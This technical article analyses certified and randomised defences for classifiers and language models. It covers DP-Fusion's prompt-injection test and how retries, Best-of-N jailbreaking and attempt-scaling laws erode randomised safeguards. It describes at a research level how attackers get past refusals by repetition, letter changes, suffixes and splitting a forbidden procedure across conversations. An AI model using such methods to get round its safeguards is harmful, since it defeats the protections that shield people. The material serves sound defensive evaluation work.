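The first look still needs the full amount of noise, so the mask does not overturn the results on high-dimensional images. The mask also gives no advantage when the attacker is limited by straight-line distance, since the attacker can then put the whole change on the pixels the mask keeps.

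The gains depend heavily on how much of the image is irrelevant. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for ordinary smoothing and the second is for the masked version.

| Test | σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy, with the largest change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures on 96 by 96 backgrounds | 1.0 | 33.8% → 56.3% | – |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 91.0% → 94.3% | 45.0% → 79.3% at 0.004 |
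| CelebA | 1.0 | 83.3% → 91.0% | 21.3% → 49.3% at 0.008 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57.2% → 57.4% | 48.9% → 50.5% at 0.001 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 43.6% → 44.5% | 21.7% → 23.1% at 0.005 |

For the CIFAR-10 test, Lyu and colleagues placed each small picture at the edge of a larger, unrelated background, so the mask had plenty to remove. The masked version beat the best competing method by 15 percentage points. Without the added background, it led by 1.3 points at σ = 1.0, and at lower noise levels using the same mask for every picture worked slightly better.

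CelebA, a set of face photographs, is a more natural test. The task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open. The mouth is small and its position varies, so a fixed mask could not help much. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the certified gain was at most 1.6 points. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

The per-pixel limits in the table are also small. A change of 0.004 is about one brightness step in an image file, and 0.008 is about two. A filter that looks for a small symbol or caption might benefit as much as the mouth detector did, but Lyu and colleagues tested only ordinary classification, not jailbreaks.

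### Denoising with a running total

The mask design fixes the amount of noise in each look in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a diffusion model, a network that turns pure noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Earlier defences added noise to an image once and used such a model to remove the noise before classification. The new method starts from pure noise and gradually guides the model towards the input image.

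At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished picture. The defence moves this prediction a fraction s of the way towards the real input and then adds fresh noise, so each guided step is another noisy look. If the attacker has changed a pixel by r_i, the step has

μ_t = r_i · s · a_t / σ_t,

where a_t is a known constant for that step and σ_t is the amount of fresh noise on that pixel. The model sets σ_t according to how the picture looks so far, so the defender cannot know in advance how much each step will add to the total.

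A privacy filter solves this problem by keeping a running sum of (s · a_t/σ_t)² and allowing a guided step only if the sum stays within a preset limit of 1/σ². *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) proves that the corresponding total guarantee for Rényi divergences holds even when each step's contribution depends on earlier outputs, as long as the contributions' sum stays within a fixed limit. Filters can also limit how much a system is used, but here the filter only determines when to stop consulting the image, and any denoising after that is post-processing.

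For each pixel, the total μ is then at most r_i/σ. Adding the squares over all pixels and taking the square root gives a bound of r/σ for the whole image, the same as for a single look with noise σ. The usual formula for the certified radius therefore still applies.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested the method on 250 ImageNet pictures and measured the share that each method classified correctly with a certificate of any size. At σ = 1.5, guided denoising with five votes per noisy run reached 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for the standard method, which removes the noise in one step. But an existing method that removes noise in several unguided steps, also with five votes, reached 45.6%, only three pictures fewer. At σ = 1.0, the one-step method did best, with 62.0%.

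Guidance produces sharper pictures because the diffusion model fills in detail, but that detail may be wrong. Shpilevskiy and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog that turns into a detailed cat. The theory lets a defence adapt without changing the radius formula, but the improvement on realistic photographs has so far been modest.

### A random choice for every token

Language models usually choose each token randomly, even without added noise. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks token j with probability proportional to exp(u_j/T), where u_j is the token's logit and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

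Sampling a token from the softmax at temperature T is the exponential mechanism with the logits as scores, since exp(u/T) for a logit u equals exp(ε · u/2Δ) when ε = 2Δ/T. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum observed this in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022). Ordinary sampling therefore satisfies differential privacy if a change in the prompt can move any logit by at most Δ.

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) uses clipping to limit how far a change to the prompt can move each logit. Its method, DP-Prompt, raises any logit below a lower bound to that bound and reduces any logit above an upper bound to that bound. If the bounds are w apart, no change to the prompt can move a logit by more than w. Sampling at temperature T then gives ε = 2w/T for each token, and basic composition gives ε = 2nw/T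 for n tokens.

With w = 5 and T = 1, each token has ε = 10, and an answer of 100 tokens has ε = 1,000. The guarantee then allows a change of prompt to multiply the probability of any answer by up to e^1,000, a number with 435 digits, so it rules out nothing. Advanced composition gives an even worse bound when ε per token is this large, because its first term alone is 5,000.

A defender can't fix this by choosing a better width w or temperature T. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 50,257 has the highest permitted logit and all the others have the lowest. That token has a probability of one half only if e^(w/T) is 50,256, which requires w/T to be about 10.8. Since ε is 2w/T, a model needs an ε of about 22 per token to give any token a probability of one half. Fluent text often requires much higher probabilities, and therefore a larger ε.

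Experiments show the same conflict. In *DP-FUSION* (2025), Thareja, Nakov and colleagues ran DP-Prompt on legal documents with a clipping width of w = 5 and got garbled text at every temperature they tried. With w = 50 and T = 0.75, the text was readable, but ε for 900 tokens was 120,000. *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) sets the clipping range from the measured logits of FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model, which gives a width of 26.71. At a temperature of 1, ε is then 53 per token.

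Utpala and colleagues judged DP-Prompt by how well it withstood attacks, not by its ε. They used it to paraphrase reviews to hide who wrote them. On film reviews, paraphrases by ChatGPT reduced an attacker's author-identification score by 46% while preserving the reviewer's opinion. When the attacker trained on paraphrases instead of original reviews, the reduction was only 26%. The formal guarantee does not explain the size of these reductions.

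### Limiting the influence of marked text

DP-Prompt's guarantee is weak partly because it treats all prompts as neighbours, so it has to cover the whole prompt. A defender may only need to limit the influence of one part. *InvisibleInk* (2025) compares a model's logits with and without some private medical text. The differences spanned a range about ten times narrower than the logits did. Clipping the differences instead of the logits therefore allows a much narrower clipping range, and a correspondingly smaller ε.

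DP-Fusion, the method that Thareja and colleagues propose, also compares two runs of the model. Someone first marks the part of the prompt whose influence needs a limit. For each new token, DP-Fusion then does the following:

- It runs the model on the full prompt and on a version without the marked text. This gives two probability distributions for the next token, p_with and p_without.
- It mixes them as λ · p_with + (1 − λ) · p_without. It chooses the largest λ from 0 to 1 that keeps the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the mixture and p_without within a bound B, in both directions.
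- It draws a token from the mixture, adds it to both versions and repeats.

The divergence never falls as λ rises, so a computer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search interval. The two runs roughly double the computation, but doing them in parallel keeps the delay close to that of a single run.

For example, suppose the marked text makes the model certain to write a particular token that it would otherwise choose one time in a million. The divergence of the mixture from p_without is then ln(1 + λ² · 999,999). With B = 0.01, λ can be at most 0.01%, so the token remains very unlikely. Its probability rises to 0.13% with B = 1, 1.2% with B = 5, and 15% with B = 10. With B = 100, the limit has practically no effect, and the token is almost certain to appear.

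### The injection test

Thareja and colleagues developed DP-Fusion mainly to paraphrase documents without revealing private details. They also tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page. They took 100 questions with retrieved passages and poisoned one passage per question with each of ten injections, making 1,000 cases. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B once on each case and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a planted phrase word for word.

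In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how much useful information the paraphrases keep under the same bounds. They marked the private details in 100 passages from court judgments, had the model paraphrase the passages with DP-Fusion, and asked it multiple-choice questions about the paraphrases. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

| Per-token bound B | Injection success | Question-answering accuracy (a different task) |
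|---|---|---|
| Marked text removed | – | 34% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.1 | – | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | – |
| 5 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 10 | 12.8% | 85% |
| 100 | 51.9% | – |
| No defence | 51.2% | 98% |

At bounds of 0.1 or less, accuracy is at most four points higher than when the marked text is removed, so a defender could get nearly the same accuracy by deleting it. A bound of 5 looks like the best compromise, since it stops nearly all the injections and recovers some of the lost accuracy. But the table does not measure this trade-off directly, because its two columns come from different tasks. The injection test did not measure whether the model still answered the original questions correctly.

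Thareja and colleagues suggest that mixing may slightly weaken the model's safety training, because the success rate at B = 100 is higher than with no defence. The difference is seven cases in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance.

The test favoured the defence. The researchers marked only the poisoned passage, so the comparison run still had all the clean passages. A real system would not know which passage was poisoned and would have to mark every untrusted one. The attacks also did not adapt to the defence, and they planted phrases the model would almost never write on its own. The bound is strongest for such phrases.

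A believable wrong answer is harder to prevent than a strange sentence because the attacker needs much less influence to produce it. Suppose that without the marked passage, the model gives each of two possible tokens, such as two dates, a 50% probability. At B = 0.01, the passage can raise the probability of one of them only to 55%, but at B = 1 it can raise it to 90%.

### What the proof covers

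The measured success rates are lower than the proof alone can guarantee. Divergences add from token to token, so an answer of 100 tokens has a total divergence D of up to 100B. Mironov gives a way to turn this into a limit on bad outcomes. For order 2, it is

Pr[bad answer with the marked text] ≤ √(e^D · Pr[bad answer without it]).

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times when the marked text is absent. At B = 0.01, D is 1, and the marked text can raise this rate to at most 1.6%. At B = 0.1, D is 10, and the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the proof guarantees nothing about a whole answer of this length. The same is true at B = 1, even though no injection succeeded there.

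Short phrases are easier to rule out because only their own tokens count toward the total divergence. Suppose a planted phrase has five tokens, and without the marked text the model has a one in ten billion chance of writing it at a given point. At B = 1, the total divergence over the five tokens is at most 5, so the marked text can raise that chance to at most about one in 8,000, which is consistent with the measured rate of zero. At B = 5, the formula no longer gives a useful limit, and the low success rate is only an observation about these particular attacks.

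Thareja and colleagues convert their guarantees to ε for the paraphrasing task and report values from 16 to 66. Even an ε of 16 allows a probability to change by a factor of almost nine million. DP-Fusion loses far less text quality than DP-Prompt for a given ε, but its formal guarantee is still weak over a long answer.

### Planted text and the user's own request

DP-Fusion suits retrieved documents because the system knows where each piece of text came from, so it can mark everything from the web and leave the user's question unmarked. The run without the marked text then shows how the model would respond to an innocent question alone, and the attacker can affect that run only through tokens already generated under the bound. The bound limits the marked text's total influence on each token, whatever the text's length or style, so the defender doesn't need to recognise an injection or guess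 its wording. This avoids the main weakness of certificates that count changed tokens.

The drawback of marking every passage is that the model must then answer the comparison run using only the question and what it learned in training. DP-Fusion can also treat each passage as a separate group, running the model once for each passage and once without any. It then averages the mixtures, which further reduces the influence of any single passage but takes more computation.

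The method fails when the user's own request is the harmful part. If the request is unmarked, both runs contain it, so a jailbreak that works in one works in the other. The two distributions are the same, and mixing them changes nothing. If the system marks the whole request, the comparison run has no question to answer. A strict bound would then make the model ignore harmless requests along with harmful ones, and a loose bound would let the jailbreak through.

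Marking only part of the request could work against a gibberish suffix, because the run without the suffix would contain the plain harmful request, which the model refuses. But the defender would first have to find the suffix, and a role-play jailbreak has no suffix to remove.

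## Repeated attempts against a randomised defence

An attacker whose jailbreak fails can send it again, and the second attempt may succeed if the defence draws fresh noise each time. A defence without randomness would refuse the same prompt again. How much repetition helps the attacker depends on whether the system acts on an exact smoothed decision, an estimate of that decision, or a randomly sampled answer.

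### Exact, estimated and sampled decisions

The exact smoothed decision is the one that most of all possible noisy copies support. Because it takes every possible copy into account, it is fixed for a given input, even though the noise is random. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and refusals on 90% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.64. The certificate covers every image within that radius, so no number of attempts there can change the decision, whatever the attacker learns from them.

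A real system only estimates this decision from n copies, and each attempt produces a new estimate that may be wrong. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is close, which keeps the chance of returning a label other than the exact decision at or below a chosen level, such as 0.1%. That limit applies to each prediction separately, so if an attacker found an image that reached it, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong label.

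Many systems also show the user a randomly drawn answer, as ordinary chatbots do when they sample each token. If a share p of the possible answers is harmful, each attempt has probability p of producing a harmful one. A certificate that refusal is the most likely outcome does not rule this out, since the model can still comply 49% of the time.

### How quickly retries add up

Let p be the per-attempt breach probability. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If each attempt draws its own noise and p stays the same, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker therefore gets at least one harmful answer with probability

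1 − (1 − p)^N.

While Np is small, this is close to Np. It passes one half after about 0.69/p attempts.

Suppose a defence makes ten copies of a prompt, each of which is safe with probability 0.7, and refuses if at least five are safe. An attempt succeeds only when four or fewer copies are safe, which happens 4.7% of the time. That may look like a fairly strong defence, but the attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the fifteenth attempt and reaches 99% by the hundredth. Safer copies postpone this:

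| Chance that one copy is safe | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.64% | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |

Making more copies of the prompt also delays a successful attack. If each copy is safe with probability 0.7 and the defender makes 100 copies, of which at least 50 must be safe, a single attempt has about a 0.0009% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 0.9%. But extra copies help the attacker if they find a prompt whose copies are safe only half the time. A single attempt then has a 38% chance of success against ten copies and a 46% chance against 100.

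Published guarantees for smoothing defences often concern a single attempt. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, propose to edit each copy at random, repair it with steps such as spell-checking or paraphrasing, and then take a vote. They prove that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − f if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

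1/2 + √(ln(1/f) / 2n).

With ten copies and f = 5%, each copy must lead to a refusal about 89% of the time. If an attacker's true chance per attempt were 5%, they would succeed at least once in 100 attempts 99% of the time. But the formula is conservative, and a ten-copy vote with that 89% refusal rate per copy actually fails on only about 0.03% of attempts.

By the same formula, the defender needs f = 0.005% to keep the total risk below 5% over 1,000 attempts. If copies lead to refusals 90% of the time, this takes 31 copies, compared with ten for a single attempt. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so planning for persistent attackers is practical as long as the refusal rate per copy doesn't fall. Lin and colleagues assume that rate in their guarantee, and an adaptive attacker will look for prompts that lower it.

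### A limit on each attempt

Differential privacy limits how far an attacker can raise p, the probability of a breach, by altering the input. If the plain request leads to a breach with probability p₀, the (ε, δ) guarantee keeps p at or below e^ε · p₀ + δ for any altered version within the protected distance.

δ only slightly reduces the margin for one averaged decision, but it can dominate under repeated attempts because the attacker may benefit from it every time. With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the limit per attempt is about 0.1%, almost all of it from δ. Over 1,000 attempts, the guarantee allows up to a 63% chance of at least one breach.

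For Gaussian noise, the exact curve gives a much better limit. By the argument behind the certified radius, an input at distance r from the plain request stays safe with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p₀) − r/σ). Subtracting this from 1, and using the symmetry of the bell curve, gives

p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + r/σ),

where p′ is the breach probability for the altered request. Cohen and colleagues mention an equivalent result from later work, which is that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A probability of one in a million corresponds to a point 4.75 standard deviations below the centre of the bell curve. An alteration with r/σ = 1 can move that point up to 3.75 below the centre, where the probability is about 1 in 11,500. With r/σ = 0.5, the limit is about 1 in 95,000.

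Over 1,000 attempts, these limits become about 8% and 1%. The table gives the highest chance of at least one breach in 1,000 attempts for other values:

| Breach probability on the plain request (p₀) | No alteration | r/σ = 0.5 | r/σ = 1 | r/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 47% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 14% |

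These figures are for a system that acts on one noisy draw. For a vote, the defender can apply the limit to a single copy and then calculate how often the vote fails. In the running example, 10% of noisy copies lead to compliance. Even an alteration of length 0.25, well inside the certified radius of 0.64, can raise this to 22%. A ten-copy vote then fails on 1% of attempts, which gives an attacker a 62% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A 100-copy vote would fail less than once in a billion attempts at the same distance.

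The limit is useful only when the alteration is short compared with the noise and p₀ is tiny. The faint change discussed earlier, which affects every pixel, has length 12.2. This is 24 times a σ of 0.5, so the formula allows a breach on practically every attempt. Masking a quarter of a prompt's tokens guarantees little even against one changed token, since its δ of 0.75 allows success on three attempts in four. Confirming that p₀ is as low as one in a million takes millions of test runs.

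### One harmful answer, or many harmless ones

The retry formula assumed a constant p, but an adaptive attacker changes the prompt after each refusal. The formula still gives an upper bound if every prompt available to the attacker has a breach probability of at most p*. Each attempt uses fresh noise, so it fails with probability at least 1 − p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All N attempts therefore fail with probability at least (1 − p*)^N, and the chance of any success is at most 1 − (1 − p*)^N. This is never more than Np*, a simpler limit known as the union bound, because the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances.

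The composition rules give a far weaker limit than the union bound on the chance of any breach over repeated attempts. With r/σ = 1 and p₀ = 10⁻⁶, the squares of the μ values add, so the total μ for ten attempts is √10, or about 3.16. The chance of any breach on ten unaltered requests is about 1 in 100,000, or Φ(−4.26). With altered requests, the composition limit is Φ(−4.26 + 3.16), or about 13.5%, while the union bound is 0.09%. For 1,000 attempts, the composition limit is near certainty, while the union bound is 8.7%.

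Both calculations are correct, but they cover different events. Composition has to cover every possible use of the ten answers, including a test that combines weak evidence from all of them to work out whether someone altered the requests. A single breach is a much narrower event because it requires one answer to be harmful by itself. The noise on that attempt limits how likely this is, whatever the other nine answers contain.

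Composition becomes the right tool when the harm is spread over many answers. An attacker might collect the parts of a forbidden procedure in separate conversations, none of which contains a harmful answer. The union bound then has no individual breaches to add up. Let q₀ be the probability that the answers to k unaltered requests would together supply the whole procedure. If the attacker alters each request by a distance r, this probability can rise to at most

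Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₀) + √k · r/σ).

With q₀ = 10⁻⁶ and r/σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.009% for four answers but 60% for 100.

The formula limits only what the alterations add. If a model answers each innocent-looking question, q₀ is high before the attacker alters anything, and the formula guarantees no protection. The four-turn conversations in the audit by Pratap and colleagues were of this kind, and they often succeeded.

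### Sending the same image again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, measured what an attacker can achieve by repetition alone. They call the effect the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Their attacker submits the same image repeatedly, sees only the label returned each time, and succeeds if any label is wrong.

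To simulate this, they ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through a network trained on noisy images. They divided the results into groups of n and treated the most common label in each group as one prediction. This gave the probability c that a prediction for that image is correct, so the classifier gets the image right N times in a row with probability c^N. They compared this with a version that reuses the same n noise patterns for every prediction, and so always gives the same answer to the same image.

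The randomised classifier's accuracy kept falling as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level. The randomised version did worse at every number of copies tested, including the 100 that Cohen and colleagues used for prediction. It draws fresh noise for each attempt, so an image it classifies correctly 90% of the time survives ten identical attempts only 35% of the time. With fixed noise, the image has a 90% chance of surviving all ten, because the classifier gives the same answer each time.

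Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where possible, although fixing the noise means losing the certificate. Their experiment probably overstates the danger for a careful defence, because they took the most common label however close the vote was. Cohen and colleagues' procedure would have abstained on many of the close votes, and a jailbreak defence can treat an abstention as a refusal. But the attacker did not alter the images. The errors came from ordinary images near a decision boundary, and a capable attacker could push other images towards one.

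An average breach rate is not enough to predict how well a defence will withstand retries, because repetition works quickly on borderline inputs and hardly at all on clear ones. Suppose attackers succeed on 1% of attempts, averaged over many harmful requests. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts per request will break 63% of them. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, 100 attempts per request will still break only 1%.

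### From exponential decay to a power law

Real requests fall between these extremes. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), trying 10,000 random variations of each request produced success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose much more slowly than the retry formula would predict if every request were equally vulnerable.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts N, as the retry formula implies. But the easy requests are broken first, and those that remain are increasingly hard. The average chance over all requests can therefore fall much more slowly, in proportion to N^(−a) for some constant a. Schaeffer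 and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this power law appears exactly when the density of breach probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). Llama 3 8B did not have enough very hard requests to produce this pattern. The attack broke every request within the permitted number of attempts, and the unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this idea to forecast the effect of many attempts from a few. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed breach probability p, and that these probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

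p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where a and b set the shape and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small a means that many requests are nearly unbreakable.

A request with breach probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging over all requests gives

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N · p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b) dp, with p from 0 to 1,

where ASR@N is the attack success rate after N attempts. Multiplying by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral is B(a, b + N) / B(a, b). The constant B(a, b) equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Substituting this gives

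1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)].

For large N, adding a to the argument of the gamma function multiplies its value by about N^a. The second bracket is therefore close to N^(−a), and

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N^(−a).

A simple check is the case a = b = 1, where all breach probabilities are equally likely. The exact unbroken share is then 1/(N + 1), and the approximation gives 1/N.

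One of the attacks that Feng and colleagues tested makes random changes to the letters of a request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, they fitted a Beta distribution with a = 0.37 and b = 2.14, which gives an average breach probability of about 15% per attempt. If every request had this probability, about one request in eight million would remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Under the Beta model, 23% would remain unbroken, and each further tenfold increase in attempts would divide that share by only 2.3.

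### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two models and two automated judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to measure the true success rates, and then checked how well SABER could predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The version that worked best starts from the measured rate after n attempts and uses the fitted a only to extend it:

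1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a.

If 25% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.37, for example, about 11% should remain after 1,000.

The obvious alternative is to measure each request's success rate over 100 attempts and put it into the retry formula. This treats a request that survived all 100 attempts as unbreakable, when its breach probability might be 1 in 500. Over the 12 combinations, the simple method missed the true rate by 12.04 percentage points on average, and SABER by 1.66. The results for one of the judges, in per cent, were:

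| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1000 | Simple method | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes from a trained model | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2 | 63.4 | 74.3 |
| Suffixes from a trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6 | 77.2 | 89.4 |
| Random letter changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 | 81.1 | 96.4 |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model | GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.7 |
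| Rewriting by a reasoning model | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7 | 86.5 | 96.4 |

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that random letter changes would succeed on 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. In two other cases, it predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 320 and 223.

Tests with one attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained suffix model succeeded more often than random letter changes on the first attempt, but by the fifteenth the letter changes were ahead. The fitted values of a explain the reversal. They are 0.16 for the suffixes and 0.37 for the letter changes, and a larger a means that the unbroken share shrinks faster. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that risk grows quickly when a is small, but their formula implies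 the reverse.)

The power law describes an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. Feng and colleagues also consider one who will accept a harmful answer to any request and picks a new request at random each time. This attacker doesn't get stuck on a very hard request, so every attempt has the same average chance of success, and the probability that all attempts fail again decays exponentially. With the values fitted for letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about half the time if they all use the same randomly chosen request, and 80% of the time if each uses a new one.

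None of these tests included a smoothing defence, but the derivation assumes only that each request has a fixed breach probability and that attempts are independent. It therefore also applies to a defence that draws fresh noise for each attempt, with p as the chance of getting past both the noise and the model. The forecast applies only to the attack that produced the data, whereas the Gaussian limit on p′ covers every alteration within its distance, including untested ones.

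### When the exponent changes

The Beta distribution passed a test of fit for nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had breach probabilities near 0 or 1. The model also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough times. If a fraction u of requests can never succeed, the success rate levels off at 1 − u instead, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a request that can never succeed from one with a breach probability of one in a million.

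A strong attack can change the curve in the other direction. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens when even the safest request keeps some minimum breach probability p_min. The unbroken share then falls roughly as

C · N^(−v) · (1 − p_min)^N,

where C and v are constants. The last factor eventually dominates, so the decay becomes exponential again. With p_min = 0.1%, this factor alone cuts the unbroken share by almost two-thirds for every 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues found a curve of this shape when they added machine-optimised text to requests for Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

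Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. In most of the paper's tests, the attacker added Gaussian noise to a prompt's embeddings, as some defenders do, and sampled answers from open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main tests used 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each. In one test, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of settling. Biroli's alternative model assumes that the logarithm of the breach probability roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than they are under SABER's Beta distribution.

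Biroli's model, fitted to 100 noisy versions of each request, predicted the share of requests still unbroken after more attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two language models. SABER's Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. If the exponent keeps rising, SABER will underestimate the attacker's success when the number of attempts is large. Feng and colleagues report that their remaining errors already tend to be underestimates.

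Biroli also explains the return of exponential decay differently. Any test set has a hardest request, and once the others have been breached, the average follows that request's exponential curve. In Biroli's data, the change came later for larger test sets, as this explanation predicts. But those attacks did not use machine-optimised text, so they don't show whether such text gives every request a minimum breach probability, as Halder and colleagues propose.

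The shape of these curves is more reliable than their height. When people checked a sample of answers from one model, only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's model extrapolated about equally well with either judge's labels, but breaking a given share of requests took many more attempts under the stricter one.

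## Fixed noise and what repeated answers reveal

A defence can stop an attacker from benefiting from retries by reusing the same noise, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. But the noise must then stay secret for as long as it is reused, and every answer may reveal something about it. Privacy researchers have studied this problem for more than twenty years, because the records in a database must also stay secret across many queries.

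### The same noise every time

Lucas and colleagues tested whether fixing the noise makes image defences easier to break. They attacked three defences on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent, a standard method that uses the network's internal values to refine an altered image step by step. For randomised smoothing, fixed and fresh noise gave almost the same accuracy under attack once each decision used about five noisy copies. Fixed and fresh noise also gave nearly identical results for a defence that adds noise and then shifts the image towards ones a trained model scores as more typical.

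The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. With fresh noise, it classified 88% of attacked images correctly. With a single fixed noise pattern, this fell to 67%, but alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Most of DiffPure's protection against this attack therefore came from the denoising rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. A stronger attack could lower any of these figures.

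Fixing the noise also voids the smoothing certificate if the attacker knows the patterns. The certificate is about the share of all possible noise patterns that lead to a refusal. If the defence always uses the same ten patterns, an attacker can search within the certified radius for an image on which most of those ten fail, even though most other patterns would stop it. Fresh noise prevents this because the attacker has to choose the image before the defence generates the noise. In the smoothing experiment, attackers who knew the fixed patterns did no better than attackers facing fresh noise, which Lucas and colleagues found surprising. Still, an image that gets past fixed noise once will get past it every time, for anyone who has a copy.

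A defender could instead compute the noise from the prompt and a secret key, so that each distinct prompt always gets the same noise. Resubmitting an identical prompt then gives the attacker no new attempt, but adding a space creates a new prompt with new noise, so the attacker can again make independent attempts. Designers of statistical databases have faced the same problem.

### Averaging the noise away

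Suppose the hospital answers the same question m times, adding fresh noise with standard deviation s to each answer. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to ms². The average is the sum divided by m, so its variance is ms²/m² = s²/m. The typical error of the average is therefore s/√m.

The hospital's Laplace noise, with a scale of 2, has a standard deviation of 2.83. The average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.28, so rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the exact count about 92% of the time. Rounding the average of 400 answers almost always gives the exact count.

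The Australian Bureau of Statistics tries to prevent this in TableBuilder, its online tool for census data. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes how the tool adds noise within a fixed range and returns zero for small counts. If two questions match exactly the same people, it adds the same noise to both answers. But an analyst can estimate the same number from questions that match different people. For example, the number of men in a suburb plus the number of women equals the number of residents under 40 plus the number aged 40 or over, and each of these four counts has its own noise.

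Asghar and Kaafar tested the idea on synthetic data protected by the same algorithm. With noise of up to 2 in either direction, they recovered the exact counts for an attribute with more than 107 values, using 400 questions per value. They also recovered small counts that the tool had replaced with zeros. They conclude that the most sound remedy is to add more noise as the number of questions grows, as differential privacy requires.

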